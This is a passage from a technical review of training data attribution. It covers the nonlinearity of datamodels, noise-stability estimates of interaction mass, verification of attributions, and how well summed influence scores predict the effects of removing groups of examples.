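Mlodozeniec and colleagues also tested whether averaging over seeds helps to choose which training images to delete. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example from the gradients and curvature of the loss, without retraining. For an image classifier on CIFAR-10, they removed the 5,000 images whose deletion was predicted to reduce validation loss the most, choosing them either separately for each seed or from the average over ten seeds. Both methods raised accuracy compared with training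 on all the data, and averaging gave the larger mean gain. The experiment used only the influence on the mean, so it doesn't show that the variance or the Wasserstein distance is useful for pruning.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that fixing the seed does not remove all the randomness, because deleting even one example can change the step at which each remaining example appears, and small differences can grow until training ends at a very different network. They also argue that noise explains much of the reported failure to predict leave-one-out effects. In their test, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs was near zero across individual runs but clear once they averaged over seeds.

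The case for one run per subset doesn't hold when we want to estimate the seed variance, because with single runs we can't tell whether the outputs differ due to the seeds or the subsets. If two runs on the same subset give outputs y and y′, the expected value of (y − y′)²/2 is the seed variance at that subset. We can then fit an ordinary datamodel to this quantity, and its weights measure how much each example raises or lowers the seed variance.

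## How close to linear are real training outcomes, and how is that measured?

The mean squared error of the best linear datamodel is B_≥2 = B_2 + B_3 + … + B_N, which is also the most that any nonlinear formula could reduce that error. Comparing two runs on the same subset measures the seed variance. If the subsets differ but have a known overlap, the comparison gives some information about interactions, without any estimate of the weights.

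The direct way to measure B_≥2 is to fit a datamodel and test it on fresh subsets. But the test error also includes error from the fitted weights, and making that part small on CIFAR-10 can take several times 50,000 training runs. Saunshi and colleagues estimate B_≥2 separately from the weight error.

### Correlated subsets

To build a second subset x′ from a p-biased subset x, we keep each training example's status (included or excluded) with probability ρ and otherwise redraw it, including the example with probability p. We do this independently for each example. The new subset is also p-biased, and an example's inclusion in x has correlation ρ with its inclusion in x′. The two subsets are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0.

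An example in x is also in x′ with probability p + ρ(1 − p), so the two subsets overlap even when they are independent (ρ = 0). With 10,000 examples and p = 0.5, each subset has about 5,000 examples, and the two share on average 2,500 at ρ = 0, 2,750 at ρ = 0.1 and 3,750 at ρ = 0.5.

The noise stability of f is the mean product of its values on the two subsets:

h(ρ) = E[ f(x) f(x′) ]

"Noise" here means the random change to the subset and has nothing to do with random seeds.

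To see what h measures, expand f(x) and f(x′) in the Fourier basis and multiply. For a single example, φ_i(x) φ_i(x′) has mean ρ. With probability ρ the example keeps its status, and the product is φ_i(x)², which has mean 1. With probability 1 − ρ the two factors are independent, and the product has mean 0. Examples are independent of each other, so φ_S(x) φ_S(x′) has mean ρ^|S|. If S and T differ, φ_S(x) φ_T(x′) contains at least one lone φ_i and has mean 0. Only the squared coefficients survive:

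h(ρ) = B_0 + B_1 ρ + B_2 ρ² + … + B_N ρ^N

Noise stability is therefore a polynomial in ρ whose coefficients are the masses. An interaction among ten examples carries over from x to x′ only if all ten keep their status, so its contribution shrinks quickly as ρ falls. h(0) is the squared mean of f, and h(1) is the mean of f². For the toy table with two cats and a dog, h(ρ) = 0.141 + 0.844ρ + 0.141ρ².

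### What one value of h can show

Theorem 3.1 of Saunshi and colleagues, which they adapt from O'Donnell's textbook, turns a single stability value into a bound on the normalised residual, B_≥2 divided by h(1):

B_≥2 / h(1) ≤ (1 − h(ρ)/h(1)) / (1 − ρ²)

For the proof, take ρ between 0 and 1. Then ρ^k is at most ρ² when k is 2 or more, and at most 1 when k is 0 or 1. Replacing each power by its upper limit gives

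h(ρ) ≤ [h(1) − B_≥2] + ρ² B_≥2 = h(1) − (1 − ρ²) B_≥2

Dividing by h(1) and rearranging gives the bound.

The theorem is useful only if h(ρ) is close to h(1), and Saunshi and colleagues give an intuitive reason to expect this. We can think of drawing x and x′ as first drawing the examples they share, then adding a different random batch to each. With plenty of training data, two networks whose training sets share many examples and differ only in these batches should behave similarly on a test example.

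This is plausible, but it doesn't prove that single-example effects explain the variation in f. A constant function is perfectly stable, and Saunshi and colleagues note that their linear approximations include constants. The bound also counts single-example effects as instability, because it replaces B_1 ρ with B_1. If f is exactly linear with mean zero, h(ρ)/h(1) equals ρ and the bound is 1/(1 + ρ), which is at least one half even though the true residual is zero. In general, the bound is at least B_1/((1 + ρ)h(1)), so it can be small only when the output hardly varies with the subset.

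Subtracting the mean makes the test much sharper. The correlation between f(x) and f(x′) is

c(ρ) = (B_1 ρ + B_2 ρ² + …) / (B_1 + B_2 + …)

If f is not constant and two training subsets have correlation ρ between 0 and 1, the correlation between their outputs is at most ρ, and it equals ρ only if f is linear. For example, two subsets with correlation 0.1 can't produce margins with a correlation above 0.1, however much data they share. Similar test behaviour is therefore not enough to establish linearity. The correlation between outputs has to be almost as high as the correlation between subsets.

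If interactions account for a share s of the variance, the formula for c(ρ) also gives limits on both sides:

1 − c(ρ)/ρ ≤ s ≤ (1 − c(ρ)/ρ) / (1 − ρ)

For example, a correlation of 0.44 at ρ = 0.5 puts s between 12 and 24 per cent.

### Estimating the residual without the weights

One value of h can't separate B_1 from the higher masses, but several values can. Near ρ = 0 the higher powers are tiny, so the height of the curve at zero is B_0 and its slope there is B_1. The algorithm of Saunshi and colleagues uses this:

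1. Choose a small ρ, and draw many pairs of subsets with correlation 0, many with correlation ρ and many with correlation 2ρ.
2. Train on both subsets of every pair, multiply the two outputs, and average the products to estimate h(0), h(ρ) and h(2ρ).
3. Fit a quadratic with non-negative coefficients to the three estimates. Its constant estimates B_0 and its linear coefficient estimates B_1.
4. Estimate h(1), the mean of f².
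5. Subtract: the estimated residual is h(1) − B_0 − B_1.

Suppose the masses are B_0 = 0.50, B_1 = 0.40, B_2 = 0.06 and B_3 = 0.04, so that h(1) = 1. With ρ = 0.1 and no estimation error, h(0) = 0.5, h(0.1) = 0.54064 and h(0.2) = 0.58272. The slope at zero of the quadratic through these points is

[ 4h(ρ) − h(2ρ) − 3h(0) ] / (2ρ) = 0.07984 / 0.2 = 0.3992

The estimated residual is 1 − 0.5 − 0.3992 = 0.1008, and the true value is 0.10. The difference of 0.0008 comes from B_3, which a quadratic can't represent. This error equals 2ρ² B_3, so it shrinks quickly as ρ falls.

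By Theorem 3.2, if f is bounded and ρ is about √ε, on the order of 1/ε³ evaluations of f are enough to estimate B_≥2 to within ε with high probability. The constant depends on the bound on f. After n evaluations, each estimate of h has an error of order 1/√n, or ε^1.5 when n is 1/ε³. The slope formula divides this by ρ, which gives an error of order ε. The missing cubic term adds an error of order ρ², which is also ε. The number of evaluations therefore doesn't depend on the size of the training set. By comparison, Saunshi and colleagues estimate that learning the datamodel by regression takes up to order N/ε² runs, or K log N/ε² with lasso when only K weights matter.

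The method requires training many models, even though the number doesn't depend on N. If the estimate of h(0.1) in the example is too high by 0.001, the slope is too high by 0.02 and the residual drops from 0.1008 to 0.0808. Errors in h grow by a factor of roughly 1/ρ, and the multipliers in the slope formula increase them further. The product of outputs from two independent subsets has variance h(1)² − h(0)², which is 0.75 here. With 600 pairs for each value of ρ, each h has a standard error of about 0.035. If the errors are independent, the three-point formula then gives the residual a standard error of about 0.9, though the residual must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing that error to 0.02 at the same ρ would take more than a million pairs for each value. By comparison, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on subsets containing half the training data to estimate the weights. The algorithm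 has an advantage when a coarse estimate is enough or the training set is much larger.

Subtracting the average output before multiplying would lower the standard deviation of the products from 0.87 to 0.5 in this example, and from 0.31 to 0.05 if the constant makes up 95 per cent of h(1).

Seed noise can bias the estimate of h(1), but not the estimates of the other values. When two different subsets are trained with independent seeds, the noise in their outputs is independent and averages out of the product. For h(1) the two subsets are the same, and squaring a single output gives f(x)² plus the seed variance on average. The algorithm would count this variance as interaction. If the seed variance is 0.5 in the example, the estimated residual rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Averaging ten seeds before squaring still leaves a tenth of the seed variance, for a residual of 0.15. Training twice on the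 same subset with independent seeds and multiplying the two outputs removes the bias.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Saunshi and colleagues tried the algorithm on CIFAR-10, training networks on subsets of 5,000 images from a pool of 10,000 training images. The networks averaged about 71 per cent accuracy. For each of ρ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, they drew 600 pairs of subsets and trained ten networks with different seeds on every subset. They then estimated the residual for the margins on 1,000 test images. Training all 36,000 networks took around 300 GPU hours, at about 30 seconds per network.

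In most of their runs, they fitted the quadratic to h at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, because including 1 gave visibly better curves. Their proof of Theorem 3.2 doesn't cover this version, so its support is experimental, but they expect a slightly modified analysis to work. In the worked example, the extra point raises the estimate from 0.1008 to about 0.108, because the quadratic also has to fit all the higher masses at ρ = 1, but it reduces the effect of errors in the other three values to roughly a third.

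Almost half of the test images had an estimated normalised residual below 0.1. Fitting a cubic instead of a quadratic made little difference. Replacing the ρ values 0.1 and 0.2 with 0.05 and 0.1 mattered more. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was about 0.8, which Saunshi and colleagues take as a sign of remaining noise. Both sets use ρ = 0, 0.1 and 1, so two fully separate experiments would probably agree less well.

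The estimated fit was best for images that the networks labelled confidently, whether rightly or wrongly. It was much worse for images near the decision boundary, where the average margin is close to zero. Saunshi and colleagues leave further study of this finding to future work.

### The constant term

The normalised residual divides by h(1), which includes B_0, the squared mean of the output. A datamodel gets this part right with its constant θ_0 alone, without any information about which examples matter. To judge the weights, we should divide B_≥2 by the variance, B_1 + B_≥2. The two ratios can be very different:

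| B_0 | B_1 | B_≥2 | Residual as a share of h(1) | Residual as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 10% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10% | 10% |

The top row has the smallest normalised residual, but its weights explain only half the variance. The bottom row has twice the normalised residual and by far the best weights.

In the CIFAR-10 result, about 44 per cent of the test images had a normalised noise stability, h(ρ)/h(1), above 0.9. If ρ is 0.2 or less, B_0 must make up at least 87.5 per cent of h(1) for these images, because the rest of h(1) contributes at most ρ times its size to h(ρ). By Theorem 3.1, the normalised residual of such an image is then at most 10.4 per cent, even if interactions produce all of its variance. The constant term alone therefore probably explains most of the residuals below 0.1.

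The pattern near the decision boundary could have the same cause. Suppose the margin on every image has a variance of 1, half of it from interactions. The normalised residual is then 5 per cent for an image with a mean margin of 3, where h(1) = 10, and 50 per cent for an image with a mean margin of 0, where h(1) = 1. The linear weights explain half the variance in both cases. There may also be a real difference between confident and borderline images, and a simple way to look for it would be to divide the same estimates by the variance, h(1) − h(0), instead of by h(1).

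### How well linear formulas predict new training runs

Ilyas and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 datamodels on held-out subsets and found a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted margins and the actual margins averaged over seeds, pooling all test images and subsets.

The constant term θ_0 also affects the pooled correlation, because average margins differ greatly between images and θ_0 can capture those differences. If the images' average margins have a standard deviation of 4, and the margin on any one image varies across subsets with a standard deviation of 0.5, then predicting each image's average for every subset already gives a pooled correlation of 0.99. Ilyas and colleagues report that the linear relationship persists within individual images, which is more relevant, but they show plots for only three random images and give no summary figure for all 10,000.

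They also compared the datamodels' mean squared error with the smallest error any deterministic prediction could achieve, which is set by the variance between seeds. The gap is the error in predicting f. It consists of the interaction mass and the errors in the estimated weights, so it is an upper bound on B_≥2 under their sampling scheme. Comparing the gap with the variance of f across subsets also avoids the constant-term problem.

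More recent measurements have produced scores from nearly perfect to very low, partly because they ask for different things. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, predict the behaviour of one particular trained model. They fix the seed, including the order in which training visits the examples, so that the output depends only on the data. They then attach an importance weight to each training example that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 is normal training, and a weight of 0 removes the example. The derivative of the final output with respect to these N weights, taken through every step of training, shows how the output responds to a slight change in the importance of each example. The prediction for a smaller training set extends these slopes in a straight line from the full one:

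predicted output = output on the full set − sum of the slopes of the removed examples

The REPLAY algorithm computes the derivative exactly, using an amount of compute comparable to training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such derivative gives predictions for every subset.

Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 per cent of the training data and retrained. They computed the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses separately for each test example, then averaged the results, so differences between examples can't inflate the score. The average was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.97 for the language model Gemma-2B trained on examples of instructions and responses. The best earlier methods scored about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and no better than chance on the language model.

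These results are strong evidence of linearity near the full training set, but at their density of 99 per cent, interactions contribute little variance. If f contains only single-example and pairwise terms, B_1 is proportional to p(1 − p) times the sum of the squared weights, and B_2 is proportional to the square of p(1 − p). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 reduces p(1 − p) from 0.25 to 0.0099. If the weights stay about the same size, the ratio of B_2 to B_1 falls by a factor of 25. A function that gets 20 per cent of its variance from interactions at 50 per cent density would then get only 1 per cent from them at 99 per cent density.

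The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that small changes in the importance weights change the slopes only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth, and they use only versions that are. They also approximate the function for a single seed, and note that averaging over seeds would make the method predict the average output.

At the low end, Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK, a gradient-based method, to estimate linear datamodels for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The rank correlation between predicted and actual losses of models trained on random subsets peaked at about 0.21. They attribute the low score mainly to the limits of current estimation methods and to randomness in training. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the target network still scored 0.19.

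Interactions, inaccurate weights and seed noise all lower a score of this kind, so a low score doesn't show that f is far from linear. If seeds account for 90 per cent of the variance between runs, even a perfect prediction of f has a correlation of only √0.1, or 0.32, with single runs. An estimate of B_≥2 that doesn't rely on fitted weights would separate interactions from the other two causes, but the ImageNet experiment did not include one.

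### Checking attributions from an untrusted party

A company that pays people for their training data might set the payments in proportion to datamodel weights. The company has a reason to understate the weights, and the suppliers don't have the computing power to train hundreds of thousands of networks to check them. Karchmer and colleagues use the residual estimate to make checking possible with little computing power. They call the company the prover and the party checking the weights the verifier.

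The obvious check is to train models on some random subsets and measure the squared error of the company's predictions. Estimating this error to precision ε takes on the order of 1/ε² training runs, regardless of N. But an error of 0.22 is hard to interpret on its own, because the lowest error any linear formula can achieve could be 0.22 or 0.022.

Suppose the company computes the correct weights and then halves them, which also halves its payments. If it adjusts the constant to match, the squared error rises by B_1/4, from 0.10 to 0.20 with the masses in the worked example. A verifier who measures 0.20 can't tell whether the company cheated or interactions make up a fifth of h(1). The verifier needs to know how far the error exceeds B_≥2, the lowest possible error.

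The simplest solution is for the verifier to run the algorithm of Saunshi and colleagues and compare the result with the measured error. This requires on the order of 1/ε³ training runs. Karchmer and colleagues reduce the verifier's share to order 1/ε² by making the prover do most of the training:

1. The verifier draws about 1/ε³ subsets in correlated pairs, chooses a seed for each, and sends the list to the prover. It secretly marks about 1/ε² of them for checking.
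2. The prover trains a model on every subset with the given seed, and returns all the models together with its attributions.
3. The verifier retrains the marked models and rejects everything if any of them differs from the prover's version.
4. From the returned models, the verifier estimates B_≥2.
5. The verifier trains about 1/ε² further models of its own, measures the squared error of the attributions on them, and accepts if this exceeds the estimate of B_≥2 by no more than ε/2.

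At ε = 0.05, 1/ε² is 400 and 1/ε³ is 8,000, although the real numbers include constants that may be large.

A dishonest prover could falsify some of the returned models to raise the estimate of B_≥2 and so make bad attributions look acceptable. If it falsifies more than about 1/ε models, a fraction of at least ε², then 1/ε² random checks will probably include one of them. If it falsifies fewer, each estimate of h moves by at most order ε². Dividing by ρ = √ε gives an error of order ε^1.5 in the slope, which is less than the tolerance. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier's work grows only logarithmically with the number of test examples whose attributions are checked at once.

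The spot checks work only if training on the same subset with the same seed reproduces the same model. Parallel computation on graphics processors can prevent this, so Karchmer and colleagues suggest comparing the models' outputs or losses within a tolerance instead. They treat f as deterministic once the seed is fixed, but the seeds in their protocol differ between subsets, so the seed variance still adds to the measured error of the attributions. Squaring the outputs of single runs to estimate h(1) adds the same amount to the estimate of B_≥2, and the two additions cancel. A verifier who removed the noise from h(1) alone could reject honest attributions.

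The guarantee also covers only the total error. Attributions within ε of the optimum satisfy

Σ p(1 − p) × (error in θ_i)² ≤ ε

At p = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the guarantee allows a single weight to be wrong by 0.2 if all the others are right. If B_1 is 0.4 and 50,000 suppliers contribute equally, each correct weight is about 0.0057 in absolute value. The guarantee therefore allows one favoured supplier to be paid about 36 times the proper amount.

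## When do the effects of removing several examples add up?

A datamodel with a small total error can still mispredict the effect of removing a particular group of training examples, such as every photograph from one supplier. A linear datamodel predicts this effect by adding up the weights of the removed examples. Theorem 4.1 of Saunshi and colleagues gives the average error of this sum exactly, and that error depends only on interactions among the removed examples.

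### The effect of removing a group

The group influence of a set I of training examples is the mean drop in the model's output when we remove any members of I from a randomly drawn p-biased training subset and retrain.

An example that is out has φ_i = −r, where r = √(p/(1 − p)). Removing the group fixes this value for every member, while the other examples stay random and their φ_i have mean zero. Averaging therefore eliminates every term of the Fourier expansion that involves an example outside the group:

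mean of f with I removed = Σ (−r)^|S| f̂(S), over all subsets S of I

The empty set contributes the mean of f, and each single member contributes −r f̂({i}), which equals −pθ_i. Subtracting the whole sum from the mean of f gives

group influence of I = p Σ θ_i − Σ (−r)^|S| f̂(S)

where the first sum runs over the members of I and the second over the subsets of I with at least two members. The first term adds up the effects of removing the members one at a time, since a single removal lowers the output by pθ_i on average. The second term is the correction for interactions.

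In the toy table at p = 0.5, removing either cat photograph lowers the mean output by 0.625, so the two effects sum to 1.25. The pair coefficient is −0.375, so removing both lowers the mean output by 1.25 + 0.375 = 1.625, which is their group influence. This is more than the sum because, when only one photograph is removed, the other partly makes up for its loss. The sum is instead too large for two examples that raise the output only when both are present. Removing either one lowers the mean output from 0.25 to 0, and removing both also lowers it to 0, so the sum of 0.5 is twice the true effect.

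Real removals usually start from a training set that contains the whole group. The relevant quantity is then the mean output with all of I in, minus the mean output with all of I out:

Σ (r^(−|S|) − (−r)^|S|) f̂(S), over all nonempty subsets S of I

At p = 0.5, r is 1, and the bracket is 2 for sets with an odd number of members and 0 for sets with an even number. All the pairwise interactions therefore cancel, and the sum of the weights is wrong only because of interactions among three, five or a larger odd number of members. For the two cats, the weights add up to 2.5, exactly the drop from removing both, while the leave-one-out effects add up to only 1.0. This cancellation may partly explain why datamodels fitted at half density predict group removals well, although it assumes that the examples outside the group are also sampled at half density.

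### Why a small average error permits a large one

Saunshi and colleagues bound the size of the correction with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

|correction| ≤ (1 − p)^(−|I|/2) √B_≥2

The same bound follows from where the datamodel g makes its errors. Because g has the same mean as f, it can get the group influence wrong only by getting the mean output wrong on subsets that omit the whole group I. A random subset omits all of I with probability (1 − p)^|I|. If g makes all its errors on those subsets, its mean squared error there is B_≥2 divided by this probability, and the bound is the square root of that quotient.

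Suppose p = 0.5 and the datamodel's typical error, √B_≥2, is 0.1. Only one random subset in 1,024 omits a given group of ten examples, so the predicted effect of removing the group could be off by as much as 3.2. Some functions reach 99 per cent of this bound. For a group of 200, the bound is about 10^30 times the typical error, which is too large to be useful. Checking the datamodel on more random subsets doesn't help, because practically none of them omits the group. The only direct test is to train models without the group.

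Adding up the effects of individual removals is much safer for a randomly chosen group than for one chosen because its members are alike. Removing a random group from a random subset leaves another random subset at a slightly lower density, where the datamodel should predict nearly as well unless the output changes sharply with density.

### A threshold that hides a group's effect

Saunshi and colleagues describe a case where the sum of the individual effects is far from the effect of removing several examples together. Feldman and Zhang's work suggests that a network labels some unusual photographs correctly only if it has trained on enough closely related ones. Suppose there are 11 related examples, and the probability of the correct label is 1 if more than half of them are in the training subset and 0 otherwise.

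At p = 0.9, a random subset contains at least six of the 11 with probability 0.9997. If we remove three, the subset must contain at least six of the remaining eight, which happens with probability 0.9619. The group influence is the difference, 0.0378. Removing a single example lowers the mean output by 0.0013, and three such effects add up to 0.0040, so the group influence is 9.4 times as large as the sum of the individual effects.

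| Examples removed | Group influence | Sum of single removals | Ratio | Minimum ratio in Lemma 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0080 | 0.0027 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.0378 | 0.0040 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.1494 | 0.0054 | 28 | 31 |
| 5 | 0.4683 | 0.0067 | 70 | 125 |

The ratio grows quickly because every removal brings the remaining examples closer to the threshold. Lemma 4.2 of Saunshi and colleagues covers this kind of function for any p above one half. If we remove n of the related examples, the lemma puts the ratio at no less than

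(2(1 − p))^(−(n−1)) / n

The proof uses Stirling's approximation, which suits large groups, and a linear approximation, which suits the removal of a small fraction of the group. With 11 related examples, the stated inequality fails once we remove four or five. The lemma also refers to the weights θ_i, while the proof uses the effects of removing single examples, which are smaller by a factor of p. Dividing the true effect by the sum of the weights instead would give a ratio of 8.5 for three examples. None of this affects the main conclusion that the true effect can grow exponentially faster than the sum.

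The weights of the best linear datamodel explain less than 1 per cent of the variance here, but the overall fit doesn't show this. The mean squared error is 0.0003 and the normalised residual is about 0.03 per cent, almost entirely because of the constant term.

### Predicting log-odds instead of probabilities

In the threshold example, the probability is already close to its ceiling of 1. The log-odds, log(P/(1 − P)), have no ceiling. Suppose the probability of the correct label is

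P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x))), with s(x) = c + w_1 x_1 + … + w_N x_N

This is a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of an additive score. Since 1 − P equals e^(−s)/(1 + e^(−s)), the ratio P/(1 − P) is e^s, and the log-odds are s(x). Removing a group from any subset lowers s by the sum of w_i over the members that were present. The log-odds therefore have no interactions, and their correction in the group-influence formula is zero. Corollary 4.3 of Saunshi and colleagues is the special case where the related examples all have the same w_i and all other examples have w_i = 0.

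For a softer version of the threshold, let the log-odds s be twice the number of related examples present, minus 11. With all 11 present, removing one lowers the log-odds by 2, and removing three lowers them by 6, so the effects add up. The probability falls by 0.0001 when one is removed and by 0.0067 when three are, which is about 21 times the sum of the three single drops. Measuring effects in log-odds doesn't work for the hard threshold, because its log-odds are infinite.

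Log-odds are not additive if the score itself has interactions. In the toy table, for example, the outputs are margins, but the two near-duplicate cats still interact. The number of classes also matters, because Saunshi and colleagues prove their result for the total probability of all the wrong labels, whereas the margin uses only the most likely wrong label. Suppose the correct label leads "dog" by 3 and "fox" by 4, so the margin is 3, and each of two training images adds 2 to the lead over "fox". Removing one image reduces that lead to 2, which lowers the margin by 1. Removing both reduces it to 0, which lowers the margin by 3, even though every lead is additive.

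The result also depends on whether we take log-odds before or after averaging over training seeds. If two seeds give log-odds of 0 and 10, the mean is 5, but the mean probability is 0.75, which has log-odds of 1.1. Averaging over seeds preserves additivity only if we take the log-odds first, as Ilyas and colleagues did by averaging margins. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that using margins may help explain why group effects in those experiments add up so well, but they did not compare margins with probabilities on real networks.

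### Any sum of fixed scores is a linear datamodel

Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which uses gradients recorded at several points during training) give each training example a score a_i without regression. Researchers often predict the output for any subset as

b + a_1 x_1 + … + a_N x_N

This formula is a linear datamodel, so its degree is at most one (*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Proposition 10). Its mean squared error at density p is therefore at least B_≥2, however accurate the gradients are. Example i's leave-one-out effect, Banzhaf value and Shapley value under the formula all equal a_i. The lower bound on the error doesn't apply if we recompute the scores after each removal, or if the formula includes interactions, as the tensor datamodels do to predict the effects of joint removals.

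Influence functions show where the additivity comes from. Like the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, they extend a slope in a straight line from the full training set. The estimated change in the network's parameters is

H^(−1) × (sum of the members' gradients)

where H is the curvature of the training loss, that is, its matrix of second derivatives. H stays the same whichever group we remove, so the estimates for single examples add up. In reality, removing a group also removes its contribution to H. For a model with one parameter and a quadratic loss, the true change is the estimate divided by 1 − c, where c is the group's share of the curvature. If the group supplies a fifth of the curvature, the true change is 1.25 times the estimate. An example's removal matters more when the similar examples that would have held the parameter in place are gone too.

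### Experiments on removing groups

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, ran the first large test of such sums. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, including spam filtering and handwritten digits, and formed 1,700 groups of training examples from each dataset. Each group contained between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training data. In most groups, the members shared a feature, belonged to one cluster or class, or all had a large influence on the same test example. They then retrained the model without each group to measure its actual effect.

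The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, though the errors were often large. The summed predictions usually underestimated the actual effect, except for groups with a negative influence on the test loss. Koh and colleagues show that neither the high correlation nor the underestimation has to hold in general, and they leave open why real datasets produce both. Group sizes varied a hundredfold, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, so part of the correlation may come from size alone. The relationship between predicted and actual effects was more curved for the loss than for a linear model's raw prediction (the log-odds in logistic regression), as one would expect from an output that saturates.

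Ilyas and colleagues tested removals on neural networks. Their datamodels' predictions correlated with actual outputs even on training subsets very different from the random ones used for fitting. They also used datamodels to choose training images whose removal would make the network misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test image. For about half of the test images, removing fewer than 200 training images (0.4 per cent of the training set) was enough. When they mislabelled the chosen images instead of removing them, 35 were enough.

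A random half of the training set omits all 200 chosen images with probability of about 10^−60, so the good fit on random subsets did not guarantee this result. The result is evidence about real networks that the theory could not provide. Saunshi and colleagues note that the effect in these experiments grew in proportion to the number of images removed, or more slowly, rather than exponentially. The label changes are a weaker test of additivity than the correlations, because a removal that lowers the margin by three times the predicted amount also changes the label and counts as a success.

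Adding up individual effects worked less well in more recent tests on groups of similar examples. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, tested six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination they formed 50 groups, each containing one random training example and the 399 others for which the model gave the most similar outputs. (On one small dataset the groups had 100 members.) They retrained from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

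The rank correlation for summed influence functions ranged from strong on the handwritten digits to near zero on the harder combinations. TRAK and TracIn did about as well as summed influence functions. All the groups for a given combination had the same size, so differences in group size could not raise the correlation as they may have in the earlier study.

Heo and colleagues then added a term for pairs. Let d_i be the estimated change in the parameters from removing example i, G the gradient of the test loss, and K its curvature. The new estimate of the change in test loss is

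Σ G·d_i + ½ Σ d_i·(K d_j)

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of members. Two similar examples with the same label shift the parameters in similar directions, so their term is usually positive, and removing both raises the loss by more than the sum. If their labels differ, the term is usually negative.

The new estimate had the highest rank correlation in all six cases and improved on the plain sum by up to 0.67. With 50 groups, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.14, so the largest gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The second sum also includes additive terms that pair each example with itself, which could contribute to the improvement. But 400 examples form 79,800 pairs of different examples, so interactions probably account for most of it.

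This correction covers only the curvature of the test loss. It still adds up the parameter changes, so it omits the group's share of the training curvature. Basu and co-authors' earlier correction for the parameter changes gave unstable results in the same experiments, and combining the two corrections either made little difference or substantially reduced the correlation. For the log-odds of a logistic regression, which are linear in the parameters, K is zero and so is the new term. The failures of summed scores in this study therefore concern the loss, and summed scores might have done better in a test on margins.

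Interactions also matter for choosing groups of examples to add. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Heo and colleagues selected training images by their individual influence and got images of only a few of the ten digits. Networks trained on these images did worse than networks trained on a random selection. For each of seven tasks, they then selected 13,534 of about 270,000 examples to fine-tune the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The average score was 57.3 when they picked the examples with the highest individual influence, 63.0 when they picked at random, and 66.9 when they included the pairwise term. On grade-school mathematics problems, the score was 19.4 with selection by individual influence and 46.8 with random selection.

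## Can interactions between training examples be estimated, and do they improve predictions?

Heo and colleagues calculated their pairwise terms from gradients, for groups of examples chosen in advance. Estimating the terms from training runs is hard because there are so many of them. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 form about 1.25 billion pairs and 21 trillion triples, but Ilyas and colleagues trained only 300,000 networks, each on half of the images.

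As with single-example weights, estimating one more coefficient by an average over m runs adds about V/m to the squared error of the predictions, where V is the variance of the output between runs. Including all M pairs in the formula removes B_2 from the error and adds about V × M/m, so it helps only if

B_2 / V > M / m

For CIFAR-10, the right side is more than 4,000, and the left side can't exceed 1. A method that estimates interactions must therefore assume either that most of them are absent or that their sizes are related.

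### If only a few coefficients are large

If a few interactions are strong and nearly all the rest are negligible, the strong pairs should be detectable. The largest of 1.25 billion independent noise values, one for each pair, is typically about 6.5 standard errors, compared with 4.7 for the 50,000 single-example weights. With 300,000 runs, a pair would therefore stand out from the noise if it accounted for more than about 0.014 per cent of V. Checking every pair for one test image takes about 4 × 10^14 multiplications, which is feasible on modern hardware, but checking every triple takes nearly 17,000 times as many.

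SPEX, the algorithm that Kang and colleagues developed for masked prompts, finds large Fourier coefficients without checking every set. It chooses which inputs to mask so that the coefficients fall into a small number of buckets:

1. Evaluate f on a structured family of 256 subsets. These values determine 256 sums, each of which adds up all the coefficients in one bucket.
2. Flip the status of some inputs in all 256 subsets, so that included inputs become excluded and vice versa, and evaluate f again. If a bucket has only one large coefficient, its sum changes sign when an odd number of flipped inputs belong to that coefficient's set.
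3. Repeat with other flips until the pattern of signs identifies the set.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other buckets, which may leave a single large coefficient in some of those, and continue.

A few flips can identify the input a coefficient belongs to. Suppose there are eight inputs, numbered from 000 to 111 in binary, and the coefficient belongs to one of them. We first flip the inputs whose first digit is 1, then those whose second digit is 1, then those whose third digit is 1. Each flip reveals one digit of the input's number, because the coefficient changes sign only if its input was flipped. When a coefficient belongs to a set of several inputs, their effects on the sign combine, so SPEX chooses its flips with an error-correcting code, the kind used to repair damaged digital messages. In the experiments, the code could identify sets of up to five inputs.

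SPEX uses three different bucketings, and the number of evaluations it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs. With the same settings, CIFAR-10 would require roughly 60,000 training runs, fewer than Ilyas and colleagues carried out. But 256 buckets can separate at most a few hundred large coefficients, and seed noise would make some signs unreliable. SPEX also needs specially designed subsets, so it can't reuse runs on random ones. Kang and colleagues tested it on masked inputs, where an evaluation requires no training.

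In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) developed a method that works with random subsets by adding the assumption that a large interaction usually comes with large coefficients for smaller sets inside it. They tested this assumption on a sentiment task and an image-captioning task by taking the set for each of the largest coefficients and removing one member at a time. The smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80 per cent of the time.

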